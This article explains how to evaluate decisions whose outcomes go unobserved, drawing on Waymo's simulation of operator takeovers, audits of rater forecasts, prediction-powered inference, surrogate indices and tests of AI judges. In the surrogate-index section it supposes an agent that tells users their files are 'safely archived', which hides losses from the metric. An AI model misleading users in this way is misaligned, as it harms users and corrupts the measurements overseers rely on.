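Companies testing self-driving cars often put a trained operator behind the wheel. When the operator expects a collision and takes control, that decision works like a foresight label. Taking control also prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, uses simulation to fill this gap. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the procedure:

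1. The simulator starts from the car's position and speed just before the operator took over, and runs the same driving software that the car was using.
2. It compares the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users.
3. If the paths overlap, a model of human behaviour predicts how the other person would have braked or swerved.
4. If the two would still have touched, analysts estimate how severe the collision would have been.

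The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps driving at normal speed. The driver behind never needs to brake. If the simulator slows the car but replays that driver's recorded path, it will show a collision that any attentive driver would have avoided.

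The data covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with operators in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them up to September 2020. Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 of them real and 29 simulated. Two of the simulated cases had also involved a real contact, but the contact was more severe in the simulation, where the operator did not step in. Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag, and in all eight another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake.

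The simulation showed no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers. Very few takeovers had anything to do with safety, so this figure is not the operators' error rate. A takeover for safety reasons can also be correct even if no crash would have followed. If a crash is 2,000 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover, the operator should take over whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 2,000. Counting every takeover without a simulated crash as a mistake would be a form of outcome bias.

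The simulated outcomes also depend on assumptions about other people. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo vehicle's lane at night. The simulated Waymo vehicle stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. The researchers had assumed that the other driver was too drunk, tired or otherwise impaired to react. If they had assumed an alert driver, the simulation might have shown no collision.

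For the published results, the behaviour model gave only one response to each situation, which could produce a systematic error. Suppose a collision happens only if the other driver takes more than 1.5 seconds to react, and 10% of drivers are that slow. A model that always uses a typical reaction time will predict no collisions in 100 such cases, when about 10 would be expected. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some cases without simulated contact might have ended in a collision. They suggest assigning probabilities to different responses as a possible improvement.

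Some of the simulator's other assumptions are easier to check. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests to confirm, for example, that the real car brakes as hard as the simulated one, though such tests can't show how a distracted stranger will react.

The 2019 data also provide little information about the worst accidents. They include no contacts, real or simulated, in the two most severe categories. With none in 6.1 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as about one every two million miles, at the 95% confidence level.

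### From simulated contacts to a decision to deploy

Waymo still uses simulated collisions to help decide whether new software is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists 12 criteria for this decision. One is a predicted collision rate, which combines real collisions, simulated ones and near misses, and is compared with a benchmark for human drivers. The paper doesn't give the targets the software must meet, so outsiders can't tell how large a simulation error would have to be to change a decision.

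Waymo tests its software in situations where another road user creates the danger, then compares the result with that of a reference model, such as one representing an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. If that driver would also have crashed, the crash alone is weak evidence against the software. People tend to judge machines by their results, so a standard that doesn't depend only on the outcome helps raters separate bad luck from bad driving.

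No single criterion is enough to decide whether to approve new driving software. The company can also approve it for only some places or weather conditions, limit how many miles it drives, and introduce it gradually. These limits reduce the harm if the predictions are wrong, much as a recovery period reduces the harm of deleting the wrong files.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the company checks its predictions against data collected after deployment. By March 2026, its cars had driven about 221 million miles without a human driver across five cities. Waymo reports that they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

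These figures are good evidence that the cars are safer than average human drivers where they operate. They don't show how accurate the simulations were, because a simulator that exaggerated every danger could also have led to safe cars. Checking the simulator would require comparing the collision rate it predicted for each version of the software with the actual rate under the same conditions.

A developer can't check a single simulated crash against a real outcome, because the operator took over, but can test the simulator on encounters in which nobody did. The simulator would get each recording only up to the moment when an operator might have stepped in, then predict the rest. The test set should include real collisions as well as near misses, since a simulator that always predicts a narrow escape would otherwise score almost perfectly.

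## Measuring the error in a rating scheme and correcting for it

Developers can test human raters as they would test a simulator, by comparing predictions with what happened. An audit of this kind has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of actions that raters scored in advance.
2. Find out how each action turned out, or simulate the outcome if waiting is impossible.
3. Show the actions and outcomes to different raters, who score the results.
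4. Compare the two sets of scores.

Both groups must score the same thing. In the example below, the first raters score the result they expect for the user, and the second raters score the result the user got. The scale runs from −1 (very harmful) to 1 (very useful), and 0 means no better than doing nothing. Luck makes single results better or worse than a good forecast, but it averages out over a large enough random sample.

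The second raters shouldn't score the decision itself, because outcome bias would then distort the comparison. As *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, scores based only on outcomes also ignore what the decision maker believed at the time. The audit therefore measures the raters' average error but doesn't show which individual scores were wrong.

### Why the sample has to be random

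Outcomes are usually known only for actions that somebody approved, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the problem arises because the data for judging a decision system come from the system itself. In lending, for example, tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate the algorithms are for all applicants, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

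Auditing only approved actions can make unbiased raters look optimistic. Suppose every proposed action is worth +0.1, and raters overestimate half of them by 0.3 and underestimate the other half by 0.3. They approve the actions they score at +0.4 and refuse those they score at −0.2. Every approved action then turns out 0.3 worse than predicted, although the raters' errors average zero across all proposed actions.

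A developer can observe the outcomes of refused actions by running them in a disposable copy of the system. Asking experts what would have happened is a weaker substitute when auditing forecasts, because the experts' answers are also forecasts. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for patients whose treatment made their recovery impossible to observe.

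A simple random sample may contain few of the errors that matter most. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives the example of an AI model that labels job postings. If 13% of postings have the feature of interest and the model misses 55% of those, a random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 misses. A developer can instead audit a larger share of deletions than of file searches, as long as they select actions at random within each group and weight each group's result by its share of all actions.

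### Why the second raters should be different people

People who have already scored an action may repeat their earlier answer or move it towards the outcome. Both happened in the experiment by Salmen and colleagues. Participants repeated earlier answers after two weeks, and those who had made a forecast raised their average probability for the actual result from 49.8% to 62.8% once they knew it, although the researchers had explained hindsight bias and told them to answer as if they didn't know the result.

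New raters shouldn't see the first score either. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms had been examined by two readers. For women at their first screening, the second reader agreed with 74.7% of the first reader's decisions to recall a woman for tests when those decisions were visible and 69.8% when the software hid them. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, hiding the decision made no difference. The study was observational, so differences between screening centres may explain part of the gap.

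Changing raters creates another problem, because the new ones may be stricter. The developer should draw both groups from the same pool and have some of the new raters score the actions without seeing the outcomes. If these raters' scores differ from the original ones, the change of raters accounts for some of the gap.

### Separating likelihood errors from value errors

Suppose a developer audits 200 actions. The first raters' scores average 0.61, and the scores given once the outcomes were known average 0.44. The gap of 0.17 doesn't show whether the first raters misjudged how often things would go wrong or how bad the results would be.

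One way to find out is to ask the first raters, on the form, for the probability that the user will have to undo or redo the agent's work. The table uses invented figures and groups the actions by the raters' answers.

| Forecast | Actions | Problems | Observed rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 60 | 21 | 35% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.28 |
| All (average 19%) | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.196 |

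When well-calibrated raters give actions a 10% chance of causing problems, about 10% of those actions do. The raters here are too optimistic at every forecast level, by 11 percentage points on average. They still rank the risks correctly, since problems become more common as their forecasts rise.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of the individual forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

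Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the problem occurred and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and raters get the best expected score by giving their honest probability. Someone who gave every action the overall rate of 30% would score 0.210, only slightly worse than the raters' 0.196. Replacing the raters' three forecasts with the observed rates (15%, 35% and 60%) would lower their score to 0.180. A fair test of that correction needs new actions, because the observed rates come from the same 200 actions.

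The form should also ask how good the result will be with and without a problem. Suppose both groups value a trouble-free result at 0.8, but the first raters expect a problem to be worth −0.2 and the second raters score actual problems at −0.4. If these values are the same for every action, the averages work out as follows:

| Chance of a problem | Value of a problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
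| 19%, as forecast | −0.2, as forecast | 0.61 |
| 30%, as observed | −0.2, as forecast | 0.50 |
| 30%, as observed | −0.4, as observed | 0.44 |

Errors about likelihood therefore account for 0.11 of the gap and errors about value for 0.06. Correcting the value first would instead attribute about 0.13 to likelihood and 0.04 to value, because the two errors multiply. In this case, showing raters the recorded failure rate would help more than showing them reports from affected users.

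The Brier score is less useful for rare harms. If the true chance of losing a needed file is 1%, a rater who always says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099. One who says 0% scores 0.0100, and one who says 4% scores 0.0108. These differences are small, but the 4% forecast is high enough to make a worthwhile deletion look like a mistake.

### Correcting the average score

The audit can also correct the scores of actions that nobody audited. Suppose the developer has 2,000 more foresight scores, with an average of 0.62. The corrected average subtracts the error measured in the audit:

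$$0.62 - (0.61 - 0.44) = 0.45$$

This method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For averages, it matches what survey statisticians have long called the difference estimator. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the foresight scores one of 0.4, the 95% margin is

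$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{200} + \frac{0.4^2}{2000}} \approx 0.07$$

The true average therefore plausibly lies between 0.38 and 0.52. Without the audit, the developer would have reported a wrong average of 0.62, with a margin of only 0.02.

The developer could also ignore the foresight scores and use only the 200 audited results. If those have a standard deviation of 0.6, the estimate is 0.44 with a margin of 0.08. Reducing that margin to 0.07 without the foresight scores would take about 270 audits, so the method requires about 70 fewer. Reducing the margin to 0.05 with the method would take about 440 audits. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the size of an audit.

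The saving depends on how well foresight scores track results. The correlation in this example is 0.56, but if it were 0.2, the margin would be 0.09, wider than the margin from the audited results alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) reduces this risk by giving the predictions less weight when they are uninformative, though estimating that weight adds error in small audits. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of audits. This minimum is 0.07 for 200 audits but 0.24 for 20.

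*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out three assumptions. The audited and unaudited actions must come from the same population, every action must have the information needed for a prediction, and the predictions must be made without using the audited outcomes. The third assumption fails if raters revise their scores after seeing the results, or if a developer tests a reward model on the outcomes used to train it. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and it makes the margin of error too small. If the choice of what to audit depends on the unseen outcomes, every method they tested gives a biased answer, including the simple average of the audited cases.

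The margin also assumes that the audited actions are independent, but 200 actions from five runs of one agent contain less information than 200 from separate runs. The margin can also be misleading when losses are rare. If 1% of deletions cause a loss, an audit of 200 deletions will include no losses 13% of the time, and accurate raters will then look too pessimistic.

Subtracting 0.17 from every score corrects the average, which helps a developer decide whether an agent is good enough to release. It does little for training, because the ranking of actions stays the same. Training requires a separate correction for each type of action, and these corrections are less certain. With 50 audits per type and the same spread of differences, each would have a margin of error of about 0.14.

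### Outcomes that take months

Some results arrive too late for an ordinary audit. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes a common substitute called the surrogate index, which predicts a long-run outcome from short-run measurements and background information.

For the backups, the early measurement could be whether anyone asks for a deleted file within 30 days. Suppose that in old records, 20% of deletions followed by such a request led to a serious loss within a year, compared with 0.5% of other deletions. If 3% of a new agent's deletions are followed by such a request, the predicted loss rate is 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 0.5%, or about 1.1%.

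*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the usual method. In this example, they mean that:

- no hidden difference between the deletions of the agents under comparison affects the results;
- the choice of agent tells us nothing more about later losses once we know the early requests and the background facts;
- requests predict losses as well now as they did in the old records.

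The second assumption fails if the new agent tells users their files are "safely archived". Requests might then fall to 1%, lowering the predicted loss rate to 0.7% even though just as many files are missing. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case, the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces the number of customers who stay.

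The method has worked fairly well when the early measure is close to the later one. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict effects on day 63. The statistical conclusions drawn from these predictions agreed with those drawn from direct measurements about 95% of the time. But of the changes that the direct measurements would have justified launching, the index identified only 79% by one count and 65% by another.

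A surrogate index differs from a short-term score. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from the index became indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

### Errors in the outcomes and the second scores

The correction replaces the first raters' average error with whatever error remains in the second scores. If the second raters exaggerate the harm of each problem by 0.1 and problems occur 30% of the time, the corrected average will be 0.03 too low, and the margin of 0.07 doesn't include this error.

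Simulating outcomes can also introduce new errors. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers contacting an AI service agent, then repeated the tasks with 31 AI models playing the customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to give more details up front and complain less. The AI models playing customers were older than today's best, but generally more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

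*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made an AI agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. Such errors could cancel out in an overall average, so developers should compare simulated and real results separately at each level of difficulty.

Automatic checks of the outcome may also disagree with users. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged as successful 70.6% of the conversations that had failed the benchmark's database check. Some people had probably got what they wanted in a way the check didn't allow, while others may not have known that the database was wrong. A developer should investigate such disagreements before treating either judgment as correct.

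A few real outcomes can correct many simulated ones by the same arithmetic as before. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) took a robot that had learned only to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 other objects. For 60 objects tested both ways, its average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. Another 700 simulated objects averaged 0.174, and adding the difference gives a corrected estimate of about 0.23. Using simulation reduced the number of physical trials needed by more than a quarter. For a second robot policy, tested with objects in four starting positions, the reduction was more than a fifth. When the researchers left out the hardest position, that policy almost always succeeded, simulated and real results were practically uncorrelated, and simulation did not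 reduce the number of physical trials needed.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the same correction works for AI judges, using a small set of human labels. But if those labels are forecasts, the corrected scores will reproduce the human raters' forecasting errors.

### Detection rates that flatter a judge

A developer may also want to know how many bad actions a judge catches. A common test is to insert faults into good runs and count how many the judge flags, but the count means little without the flag rate for the same runs before the faults went in. Subtracting that rate gives the judge's paired discrimination:

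$$\Delta = \text{flag rate with the fault} - \text{flag rate without it}$$

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, applied this to AI judges of a scripted customer-support agent. Some of the faults were silent, meaning the customer still got the right refund or referral. One such fault was issuing a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible.

A judge that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 45% of the silent faults, only 4.8 percentage points more than it flagged on the matching clean runs. Most of these faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. When a fault did change the refund or referral, the judge flagged it 84% of the time, 39.3 percentage points more often than it flagged the matching clean runs.

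The same model did much better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of 100 clean runs. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of its flags would be false alarms. It also missed most of the invented promises that Mohammadi added to replies, so the final answer may still need a separate check.

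The same test would work for people who approve an agent's actions. A developer could prepare pairs of deletion requests that differ only in whether the log shows another team using the folder, and give each version to different reviewers. If reviewers refuse 45% of the dangerous requests and 40% of the harmless ones, they are mostly refusing because the request is a deletion, and the log entry has little effect on their decisions.

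### Raters who contradict themselves

Some scores may not reflect any stable judgment. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked in two public datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two equivalent requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. Across pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

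These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters may not have been more accurate, though. People who rate almost everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves, which could explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

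They describe four checks, which compare a person's answers:

- to the same item at different times;
- to different wordings of the same question;
- to the same options in a different order;
- to different items that involve the same value.

A developer can include a few such repeats in an audit. But a rater who puts the chance of losing a file at 4% every time will pass them all, even if the true chance is 1%. Raters may also remember their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

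Because removing raters can change the result, the developer should set the rule for removing them before seeing any outcomes. The rule must apply to the first raters' scores for both audited and unaudited actions. Otherwise, the developer will measure the error of one group of raters and subtract it from the scores of another.
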